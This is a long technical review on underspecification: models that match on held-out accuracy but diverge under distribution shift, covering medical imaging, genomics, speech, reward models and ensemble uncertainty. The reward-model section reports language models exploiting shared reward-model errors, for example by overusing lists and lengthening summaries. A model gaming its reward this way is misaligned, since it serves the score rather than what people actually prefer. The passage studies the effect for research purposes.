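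D'Amour and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. AUCs vary more in small samples, and the new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set. After accounting for the difference in sample size, they still found a larger spread on the new camera (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

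Two of the models also differed in calibration, the match between predicted risk and how often the disease is present. Their calibration was almost identical for the four familiar types of camera but clearly different for the new one. Even if both models ranked patients equally well, a clinic that refers everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, for example, could refer different numbers of patients depending on which model it used.

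The study is good evidence that the models respond differently to the new camera, but weak evidence about how much harm would follow. It covers ten models and one unfamiliar camera, and it doesn't follow any patients through treatment.

The source of the ambiguity is easier to see in the genomic case. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects the trait. A common solution is to group correlated variants into clusters and use one from each.

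D'Amour and colleagues predicted eye pressure using data from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They found 4,054 genetic variants associated with eye pressure and sorted them into 129 clusters. They built 1,000 linear models. One used the variants chosen by a standard program, and each of the other 999 used one variant chosen at random from each cluster. The training data came from 82,309 people of British ancestry, as judged by their genetic similarity to participants who called themselves British.

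The models had similar errors on another 9,662 British participants, but their errors varied far more on 14,898 participants of other ancestries. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.135, so a model's rank on the British data accounts for less than 2% of the variation in its rank on the other data. The model produced by the standard program was slightly better than most on the British data but had no advantage on the other data.

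Variants in one cluster are correlated, like the two sensors, although their correlation can be much weaker than 0.99. In the training population, a model can use one variant in place of another with little loss of accuracy. But the two may occur together less often in a population with a different ancestry, and then it matters which one the model uses.

The 1,000 models differ because D'Amour and colleagues chose different genetic variants for each, not because of random seeds in training. A laboratory that always used the standard program would get the same model every time, but the program's choice of variants would be just as arbitrary for the new population.

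### Speech models in 2026

These cases use models from 2020 or earlier, but the same pattern appears in a much more recent type of model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which transcribes speech by connecting a speech encoder to a language model. They trained it with six different seeds on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech.

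On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the six models' word error rates (roughly the number of transcription mistakes per 100 words) were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The model with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and the dropout. With dropout turned off, 78% of the variation remained in the main fairness measure, which compares error rates across ethnic groups. The order of the data is the most likely source of the remaining variation, although small differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic could also contribute.

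Different seeds would also lead to different conclusions about fairness. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six models' error rates spanned 4.68 points. The usual confidence interval for a single model, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A researcher who trained one model and published that interval would greatly understate the uncertainty in the pipeline's error rate.

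Ginjala and colleagues repeated the test with an 8-billion-weight version of the model, about four times larger. The spread was 0.06 points on held-out recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice. The pattern was the same with a smaller gap, but they used only three seeds for the larger model. If both models varied equally, three seeds would typically span about two-thirds as much as six, or 5.7 points on Common Voice. The larger model may therefore be more stable, but three runs are too few to be confident of that.

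More training data helped in some respects, but more training of the same kind evidently does not reliably reduce the variation between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. With 460 hours of speech, the seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons of fairness measures. With 960 hours, including more difficult recordings, it did so in only 6. However, the variation between seeds grew by 37% when the data increased from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, and it also grew when the model trained for three passes through the data instead of one.

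These models all adapt one commercial speech system to English audiobooks, so the numbers can't be applied to other systems. But the results show that recent models built on large language models can still have this problem.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores to improve the language model. Improving the language model changes the answers that the reward model has to score, so the training itself creates a distribution shift.

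Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much reward models trained with different seeds agree before and after this shift. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. One task was judging summaries of Reddit posts. On average, the 25 models of the largest size chose the summary that people preferred in 71.4% of held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Marx and colleagues' bound implies that models with accuracy this modest can disagree often, even on ordinary pairs.

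Comparisons alone can't fully determine a reward model, because the standard training objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes the reward model but not the value of the objective. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this harmless ambiguity with a small penalty that keeps scores near zero, so the ambiguity doesn't explain their results.

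The first experiment used the reward models to choose the best of several answers from a language model. When two reward models from different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for answers from an assistant. That may be harmless if several answers are equally good. The scores are better evidence that the difference matters, because reward models from other pretraining seeds scored the chosen answers significantly lower than the model that had chosen them.

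Choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for errors in the scores. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, but a reward model's scores contain random errors. The top-scoring answer will usually be one that the model overrates. A second model with different errors will give that answer an ordinary score, while a model with the same errors will overrate it too. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining seed shared many of these errors, even when their fine-tuning seeds differed.

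They also trained language models to produce answers that reward models scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the language models' original behaviour. As this training went on, the reward models' rankings of the answers agreed less. Agreement was lowest between reward models with different pretraining seeds, and it fell most when the penalty was weak.

Training a language model against a reward model causes a more dangerous shift than a new camera does. It pushes the language model's answers towards the reward model's particular errors, because errors that favour an answer raise its score. This happens without anyone intending it, whereas D'Amour and colleagues had to construct the harmful shift in the random-feature model deliberately.

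Averaging the scores of five reward models helped. For the largest models, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one, according to a still larger reward model:

| Scores used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The pretraining seed determined both a model's initial weights and which part of a large text collection it saw, so the advantage of the last row may come partly from more varied data. Repeating the pretraining also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later work on ensembles that need less, for example by giving one shared network several output layers or small sets of extra weights. The members of such an ensemble share their pretraining, which limited the benefit of ensembling in the experiments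 above.

Averaging reward models doesn't remove errors they all share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so the average did too.

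More recent evidence also suggests that pretraining has a larger effect than the fine-tuning seed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested language models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two sets of instructions, with three seeds for each combination. The seed changed the biases somewhat, but models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions. Because the two pretrained models differed in architecture and data, this experiment can't isolate the effect of a pretraining seed.

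### When the loss landscape predicts behaviour

Flat paths and barriers in the loss landscape don't generally show whether two networks compute the same function, but for some fine-tuned language models they do predict which strategy a network uses.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss along straight lines between text classifiers fine-tuned on the same task. The tasks were MNLI, recognising questions that mean the same thing, and judging whether sentences are grammatical. On each task, the models formed clusters. The loss stayed low between models in the same cluster and rose sharply between some models in different clusters.

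Models in different clusters behaved differently under distribution shift. On MNLI, models in one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while those in another used rules based on sentence structure. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), dividing McCoy and colleagues' 100 models by their scores on the word-overlap examples in HANS gives almost the same two groups as dividing them by connectivity.

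Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers on ordinary test data. The loss between two models on that data helps identify their strategies, even though each model's accuracy reveals almost nothing about them. This gives some support to McCoy and colleagues' conjecture about separate minima. It also offers a way to sort a batch of retrained models with little computation before running any stress tests. The barriers don't show which cluster is better, so someone still has to test at least one model from each. Even the better strategy may not be good enough. The best of the 100 models was right on only 55% of all the word-overlap examples in HANS where the rule fails.

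Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked more generally whether networks that rely on different cues are connected. They count two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unchanged. For example, a network that recognises a bird by its shape is dissimilar to one that relies on the background, because changing the background should alter only the second network's prediction. They argue that two networks that are not linearly connected use different mechanisms.

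This can't be literally true of every pair of networks, because a barrier can also separate two copies of the same network that differ only in the order of their units. The claim is more plausible once reordering has been ruled out as the cause of the barrier, which may be why connectivity is so informative for fine-tuned models. McCoy and colleagues' models all started from the same pretrained weights, so their units probably still correspond to one another, and reordering is unlikely to explain a barrier between them.

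A loss barrier between two fine-tuned models is a reason to suspect that they use different strategies, but the absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee that they behave alike, because a low-loss line can also connect different predictors.

Lubana and colleagues also used their result to show that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a network's reliance on a misleading cue. A developer who finds such reliance therefore can't assume that further training on better data will correct it. The researchers proposed a method that uses connectivity to change which cues a network relies on, and tested it on several synthetic datasets.

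### Cues that coincide in training

Two conditions recur in these cases. One is that the training data contain cues that usually occur together, so a model can predict well from either, but the cues separate in deployment. In MNLI, word overlap usually coincides with entailment. In the British genetic data, a variant that affects eye pressure occurs together with neighbouring variants. Nobody has identified the cues for the new camera or the speech recordings, so this explanation is an inference in those cases.

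D'Amour and colleagues examined a hospital model that shows how hard such cues can be to separate. It predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from patients' records. Doctors diagnose the injury from blood tests, most of which are routine and done between midnight and noon. Tests at other times are more often for patients who need close monitoring. Kidney injury is about equally common at all times of day, but about 9% of afternoon and evening tests show it, compared with 5 to 6% of earlier ones. The time of a test is therefore a clue to how worried the doctors were, and another hospital might schedule its tests differently.

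D'Amour and colleagues tested how far the models relied on this clue by altering the recorded times and removing blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis. They compared two models that differed only in their random seed. When they moved records from the early morning to the afternoon, one model withdrew 1,400 of its warnings and the other withdrew 1,206, but only 423 of the withdrawn warnings were common to both.

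A model trained without the recorded time of day performed as well on held-out data as before, so that column was unnecessary. But the time could still be recovered from the other features with 85% accuracy. Deleting an unwanted cue may therefore achieve little when other features carry the same information.

The second condition is that developers choose the final model by held-out accuracy alone. Even on ordinary data, this may barely improve accuracy. Among Jordan's 1,000 fine-tuned copies of the smaller BERT model, the 15% with the best validation scores were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set. Choosing this way is even less likely to help under distribution shift when accuracy on the shifted data is almost unrelated to held-out accuracy, as it was for HANS and the polygenic scores.

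A developer can change the second condition by adding a stress test to the selection rule. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this needn't reduce held-out accuracy, because one of the near-optimal predictors may already pass the test. McCoy and colleagues suggest changing the pipeline, by giving models a stronger bias towards the right kind of rule or by using training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

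The two conditions make deployment instability possible but don't guarantee it. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models scored between 0% and 4% on the passive sentences, where the word-overlap rule also fails. The cues had coincided in training in this case too, but the pipeline led every model to much the same wrong answer, so trying another seed would not have helped.

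## How is deployment instability told apart from a shared failure and from noise?

All the accurate predictors from a pipeline can fail in the same way because they learn a pattern that predicts well in the training data but doesn't hold in use. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this structural failure from deployment instability, in which equally accurate predictors behave differently in use.

Their example of a structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that reacts to surgical ink. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. If ink appears more often around melanomas than around harmless moles in the training images, it helps predict the diagnosis. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on three sets of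 images, each showing 130 lesions. Of the 107 harmless moles in each set, the network wrongly flagged 17 without ink and 58 with it. Cropping the images to remove the ink reduced the false alarms to 3.

Winkler and colleagues tested only one network, so their study can't establish that every network trained on such images would react as strongly. The argument for calling the failure structural comes from the training data. If ink is more common around melanomas in the training images, a network that uses it will score better on held-out images from the same clinics, and selection by held-out accuracy will favour that network.

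To avoid a structural failure, a developer therefore has to accept slightly lower held-out accuracy or change the data. But in deployment instability, one of the equally accurate predictors may already work better in deployment.

### Fifty networks and a large common fall

Both problems can affect the same networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took one copy of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They tested both groups on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the ordinary test images. The table gives average accuracy at the strongest level of each corruption, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets:

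| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points. Accuracy varied much less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, although that is about 24 times the standard deviation on ordinary images. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 networks would be about 5 points above average, so picking the best seed would recover less than a tenth of the drop.

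Not all of the shared drop in accuracy is structural failure in the strict sense, because pixelation destroys information and even an ideal predictor would lose some accuracy. BiT's 55.5% accuracy suggests that much of ResNet-50's drop was avoidable, but BiT is a different pipeline with far more data and higher accuracy to begin with.

### A failure that every seed shares may still be a choice

The results on pixelated images may understate how serious underspecification is. D'Amour and colleagues call variation between seeds a "conservative indicator". Changing the seed produces only some of the predictors with nearly equal held-out accuracy, and the others may differ by more.

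An experiment in *Predicting is not Understanding*, by Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, shows how much a comparison of seeds could miss. Each training image is a collage of four tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1, a car or a truck, a pullover or a coat, and a house number 0 or 1. During training, every tile predicts the label, so a network could use any of them. In each of the four test sets, only one tile still does.

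Ordinary training produces a network that relies on a few pixels of the handwritten digit. It scores about 99% on the test set where the digit is informative and about 50%, which is chance, on the other three. If every seed produced such a network, the spread between seeds would be almost zero on all four tests, even though nothing in the training data determines which tile the network should use.

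To find the other solutions, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained several networks at once with two extra penalties:

1. They calculated each network's input gradient, which measures how its output responds to a small change in each pixel. The first penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients, so it is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and the networks respond to different changes.
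2. The second penalty keeps the gradients close to directions in which natural images vary. Without it, the networks could satisfy the first penalty by differing only on unnatural inputs.

Predictors trained with these penalties learned predictive features that ordinary training ignores. The penalties change the pipeline, so these predictors may not belong to the original pipeline's near-optimal set, but they do show that the data permit predictors that use those features.

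A failure shared by all seeds can therefore have two causes. The data may favor the wrong pattern, or they may fit the right and wrong patterns equally well while the pipeline's implicit bias always leads to the wrong one. In the ink example, a developer could test this by training a network to ignore ink. If its held-out accuracy were just as high, the data wouldn't require networks to use the ink, and a change in the pipeline could remove the failure without lowering held-out accuracy.

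The range across seeds is a lower bound on the range across all equally accurate predictors. This holds only for real differences, since a small test set can make the observed range too wide.

### Checks for a real seed effect

D'Amour and colleagues look for several signs that a difference between seeds is real and matters:

1. The spread on the stress test is large compared with the spread on held-out data.
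2. Held-out accuracy correlates only weakly with the stress-test score.
3. The differences are systematic. For example, one network may fail consistently on a particular kind of sentence, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT models did.
4. The spread is larger than the finite size of the test set can explain.

We can make the last check with a permutation test. For each image, we record which networks were right and then shuffle those results among the networks. Each image stays as hard as before, but any consistent advantage of one network disappears. Repeating this many times shows how much spread the choice of test images produces by itself.

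We can work out roughly what such a test would find for the pixelated images. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 19.7%, shuffled results would have a standard deviation of at most about

√(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000) = 0.18 percentage points.

The observed value is 2.4, so some ResNet-50s really are better than others on pixelated images.

ObjectNet gives a less clear result. About 18,600 of its images belong to classes that ImageNet also has, so the same formula gives a limit of 0.32 points for ResNet-50. The observed 0.2 points could come entirely from the choice of images. Jordan detected a true standard deviation of 0.18 points on ObjectNet, but he needed 1,000 networks. For BiT, the low disagreement rate gives a lower limit of about 0.26 points, and the observed 0.5 points is well above it. Part of the 0.5 may not be due to the seed, because D'Amour and colleagues also varied the distribution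 used to initialize BiT's new output layer.

Networks with almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet still gave different answers. These are the average disagreement rates between pairs:

| Networks | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet, classes shared with ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

Two ResNet-50s disagree on half of the ObjectNet images, so they are clearly different predictors there. Both these and the BiT networks disagree more on ObjectNet than on ordinary ImageNet mostly because they are wrong more often. As a share of the error rate, disagreement rises only from 66% on ImageNet to 69% on ObjectNet for the ResNet-50s, and from 46% to 53% for BiT.

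Calculations like these treat the test images as independent, which medical images often aren't. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *Accuracy on the Line* for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, where many images come from the same slide or hospital. When they replaced varied CIFAR-10 test images with many altered copies of a few, the spread of accuracy under shift grew substantially, and by much more than when they did the same to the training images. Ten thousand images from a few slides may therefore provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent images.

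Very large test sets create the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. When Banerjee and colleagues compare the distribution of one network's confidence with that of an ensemble of the others, they measure the size of the difference by the smallest share of test examples they would have to discard to make it no longer significant.

The dermatology case in the 2020 study shows how much the sampling check matters. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model that identifies skin conditions and compared the resulting predictors on patients with different skin types. The predictors had similar accuracy on the whole test set but differed more within individual skin types.

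Smaller groups would produce wider gaps even if all the predictors were equally good. Suppose that for 20% of patients, one of two equally good predictors is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of √(0.2/3,000), or 0.8 percentage points, on 3,000 patients, but 4.5 points on 100 patients.

After accounting for sampling, D'Amour and colleagues found variation beyond noise in only one skin-type group, with p = 0.03, meaning that noise alone would produce a spread at least that large about 3% of the time. If there were four groups, the chance of at least one such result would be about 11%. The dermatology result is therefore a reason to test more patients in that group, but it is weak evidence that the seed affects how well the model works for them, far weaker than the evidence from the pixelated images.

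### When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

The second check, a weak correlation with held-out accuracy, is the subject of a wider dispute. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that held-out accuracy often predicts accuracy under shift almost perfectly. Their models included neural networks, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression, with different settings, seeds, lengths of training and amounts of data. For many shifts, all of them lay close to one line:

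Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 95% becomes 1.64. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 95% held-out accuracy would score about 87.5% under shift, and one with 99% would score about 94.8%. Both models lose accuracy under the shift, but the one with higher held-out accuracy still scores higher.

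| Shift | Share of variation explained (R²) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, new images collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, images from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
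| The same wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

To explain the line, Miller and colleagues analyse a simple case where each class is a round Gaussian cloud. The shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given linear classifier's weights, so the movement hardly affects which classifier does better. The deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The argument fails if someone chooses the direction after seeing the classifier, as D'Amour and colleagues did to find a shift that harmed one random-feature model but not another.

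The theory also predicts a failure when the shift changes the shape of the clouds, as adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images does. R² was only 0.44 with that noise, but it rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same covariance as the images.

Camelyon17 was the clearest natural exception. The test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital. The random seed can't explain all of this variation, because it remained large when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong random alterations of the training images reduced the variation considerably but didn't eliminate it.

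The choice of seed can have a real effect even when the line fits almost perfectly. If accuracy under shift has a standard deviation of 10 points across a varied collection of models, an R² of 0.996 leaves typical deviations from the line of about 0.6 points. That is negligible when choosing between an old architecture and a new one, but it's several times the 0.1-point standard deviation between ResNet-50 seeds on ordinary images. The line may therefore be almost no help in choosing which seed to keep.

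The line also describes only accuracy, so models close together on it can still differ in their individual predictions. Earlier work that Miller and colleagues cite found a linear trend for ImageNet models on ObjectNet, but two ResNet-50s with nearly equal accuracy on that test disagreed on about half of the images.

### When better held-out accuracy makes things worse

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that held-out accuracy can be misleading. They started with ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different seeds, then retrained only the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for between one and ten epochs.

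In nearly all of the ten networks, training the last layer longer slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The last layer's seed made little difference. The trend was much clearer when Teney and colleagues added a penalty that made the last layers rely on different features, because the accuracies then covered a wider range.

An earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues compared many models and found no inverse relations. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result from their own data by keeping only the last layers trained for ten epochs and plotting all ten networks on one graph. The points formed a vertical line because their held-out accuracy was similar while their accuracy at the new hospital varied widely. The inverse relation disappeared because it existed between epochs within each network, and the graph included only one epoch.

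They then trained standard networks on five other datasets, with ten seeds per method, and found some degree of inverse relation on four of them. One was a bird dataset in which the background usually matches the bird during training. Another contained research papers, with later papers as the test set. On both, the epoch with the best held-out accuracy was often not the best under shift.

A calculation based on their model shows how this can happen. Suppose the target y equals a reliable feature plus noise with a variance of 0.5. A second feature equals y plus separate noise, whose variance is 0.5 in training but rises to 4 in deployment.

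| Predictor | Squared error in training conditions | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of both features | 0.25 | 1.125 |

Training selects the average because it halves the training error, but in use the average has more than twice the error of the reliable feature alone. This is a structural failure because the predictor that fits the training data better does worse in use.

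In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that noisy data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to reverse the usual positive correlation. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier's error under shift must be large.

The two sides of the dispute mostly cover different shifts and compare different models. Miller and colleagues found their closest linear fits on new versions of familiar datasets, images from other sources and some corruptions, across models whose accuracy varied widely. Teney and colleagues found inverse relations on datasets chosen for research on distribution shift, by following individual networks through training. They suggest that positive correlations are typical of mild shifts and that inverse ones become more likely as more of the cues that helped in training become misleading.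 They call this ordering informal and say it's difficult to estimate how often inverse relations occur.

Later work supports the emphasis on misleading cues. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a model's performance under distribution shift. The methods failed when the test groups were defined by an attribute with a strong but misleading correlation with the category, but they didn't fail in this way when the groups were the categories themselves. To judge whether to trust held-out accuracy, a developer therefore needs to know both the size of a shift and whether it breaks a correlation that the model has learned to use.

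The usual test for deployment instability can't detect an inverse relation, because it compares only predictors with nearly equal held-out accuracy. Teney and colleagues make the same criticism of studies that discard every model below the best held-out score. To find a structural failure of this kind, a developer also has to run the stress test on less accurate models, including earlier checkpoints from the same training run.

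## Does disagreement within an ensemble warn of failure in deployment?

A developer designing a stress test must guess in advance what might go wrong, and usually must collect labels. Counting disagreements in a deep ensemble requires neither, because the developer can run every member on the inputs received in deployment and compare their predictions. The count would reliably warn of failure if it rose whenever the predictor was failing and stayed low otherwise.

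But members can disagree while the predictor is sound, and agree while it is faulty. In this table, a sound predictor is one that does about as well in use as its held-out accuracy suggests:

| | Sound predictor | Faulty predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Members agree** | Nearly all of Jordan's networks label the easy CIFAR-10 images correctly | All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models fail on passive sentences |
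| **Members disagree** | Jordan's networks disagree on about 5% of test images but have almost equal accuracy | The same BERT models score between 0% and 66% on sentences with subject and object swapped |

Disagreement among Jordan's networks identifies hard images, which may be worth checking individually, but it isn't a sign that the error rate has risen. The passive sentences are more worrying, because disagreement would have given almost no warning that the BERT models were nearly always wrong. Each model was right on at most 4% of these sentences, and the test has only two possible answers, so any two models gave the same answer on at least 92%.

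### Doubt under distribution shift

An ensemble's averaged prediction can be uncertain because every member is unsure or because confident members contradict one another. Researchers usually separate the two with entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (even odds). The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the members' average entropy plus a remainder, the mutual information, which measures disagreement. For two members:

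| Probabilities the members give to "cat" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 99% and 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 60% and 40% | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

The first row might describe a blurred photograph that nobody could label. In the second, the members have learned functions that conflict on this input. In the third, the members choose different labels, so the disagreement rate counts a full disagreement, but the mutual information is close to zero. Whether an ensemble gives a warning therefore depends partly on the measure. In their review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report criticism that mutual information is too low when the members' predictions differ but each is spread across labels. Mutual information is still the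 default, and its proposed replacements have not been systematically tested.

The main evidence for ensembles under distribution shift comes from an older benchmark. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift, measuring both accuracy and calibration. Gillis and Trappenberg's review describes the benchmark as the standard demonstration that ensembles degrade most gracefully as image corruptions get stronger, although they do still degrade. The review also concludes from it that good calibration on ordinary data is a weak predictor of calibration under shift.

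Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that deep ensembles are still the standard for uncertainty estimates in 2026, but that their advantage shrinks once the individual members are properly calibrated, and that much of it comes from training several networks instead of one. Some single networks detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as ensembles do, by measuring how far the network's internal features for an input lie from those for the training data. This method can flag an input even when an ensemble's members would agree on it, but it can miss a failure when the input looks familiar and a cue in it has stopped being reliable.

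The review also describes Kirsch's finding that disagreement can collapse in ensembles of large models. A large network may act like an ensemble of smaller ones, so that much of the averaging has already happened inside each member. If so, an ensemble of large models could give fewer warnings without making fewer mistakes.

The training seed can also affect how well a detector flags unfamiliar inputs. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of an image classifier, DenseNet121, on ImageNet from different seeds. The five networks had accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. They then applied detectors that use a single network's outputs or internal features to spot images unlike the training data. They set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted.

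For the RankFeat detector, that share ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% on one set of images, depending only on the seed. A simpler detector, based on the network's highest class probability, varied much less, from 55.68% to 60.97% on a set of nature photographs. A developer who validated RankFeat on one network and then retrained the network could end up with a far worse safeguard even if the network's accuracy stayed the same. Averaging the networks' outputs or features before applying the detector reduced the variation and improved detection.

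### Estimating accuracy without labels

On familiar data, two networks from one pipeline disagree about as often as each is wrong, but this near-equality can fail under shift. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a less direct relationship that survives many shifts. It builds on the line that Miller and colleagues fitted between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift, using the probit function Φ⁻¹. When accuracy follows such a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks does too:

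Φ⁻¹(agreement under shift) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(held-out agreement) + b,

with nearly the same a and b as the line for accuracy. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so this gives a way to estimate accuracy on new data:

1. Collect a varied set of networks trained for the task.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on held-out data and on unlabelled data from the new source.
3. Fit a line to the results and check that the points lie close to it.
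4. Use the line to convert each network's held-out accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on the new data.

A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others under shift. Baek and colleagues compared it with the direct method, which treats agreement as if it were accuracy. The last two columns give the average error of the estimates in percentage points:

| Shift | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Line method | Direct method |
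|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |

The method does worst on the last two shifts, where accuracy doesn't follow a line either. But a developer can see the poor fit without labels and treat it as a warning.

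The check is incomplete, however, because without labels a developer can confirm that the agreement line is straight but not that it matches the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement points lie almost perfectly on a line, but that line differs slightly from the accuracy line. For a network with 95% held-out accuracy, the agreement line implies 87.6% accuracy on the new images, while the accuracy line gives 83.5%.

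No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can avoid this problem entirely, because the networks' agreement is the same whatever the correct labels are. Baek and colleagues accept that every such method needs some assumption about the shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes how regrouping images by how blue they are can break the link between agreement and accuracy by changing the balance between rare and common features.

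A deep ensemble is also poorly suited to fitting the line. Its members have nearly equal accuracy and pairwise agreement, so their points bunch together and barely determine a slope. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 networks for most shifts, with many architectures. Saved checkpoints from a single training run can be enough, because they range from poor to good. With such checkpoints, the average error was 2.19 points on another new version of CIFAR-10 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2. Errors of this size are acceptable for deciding whether a pipeline has broken down in a new setting, but too large for choosing between seeds whose accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point.

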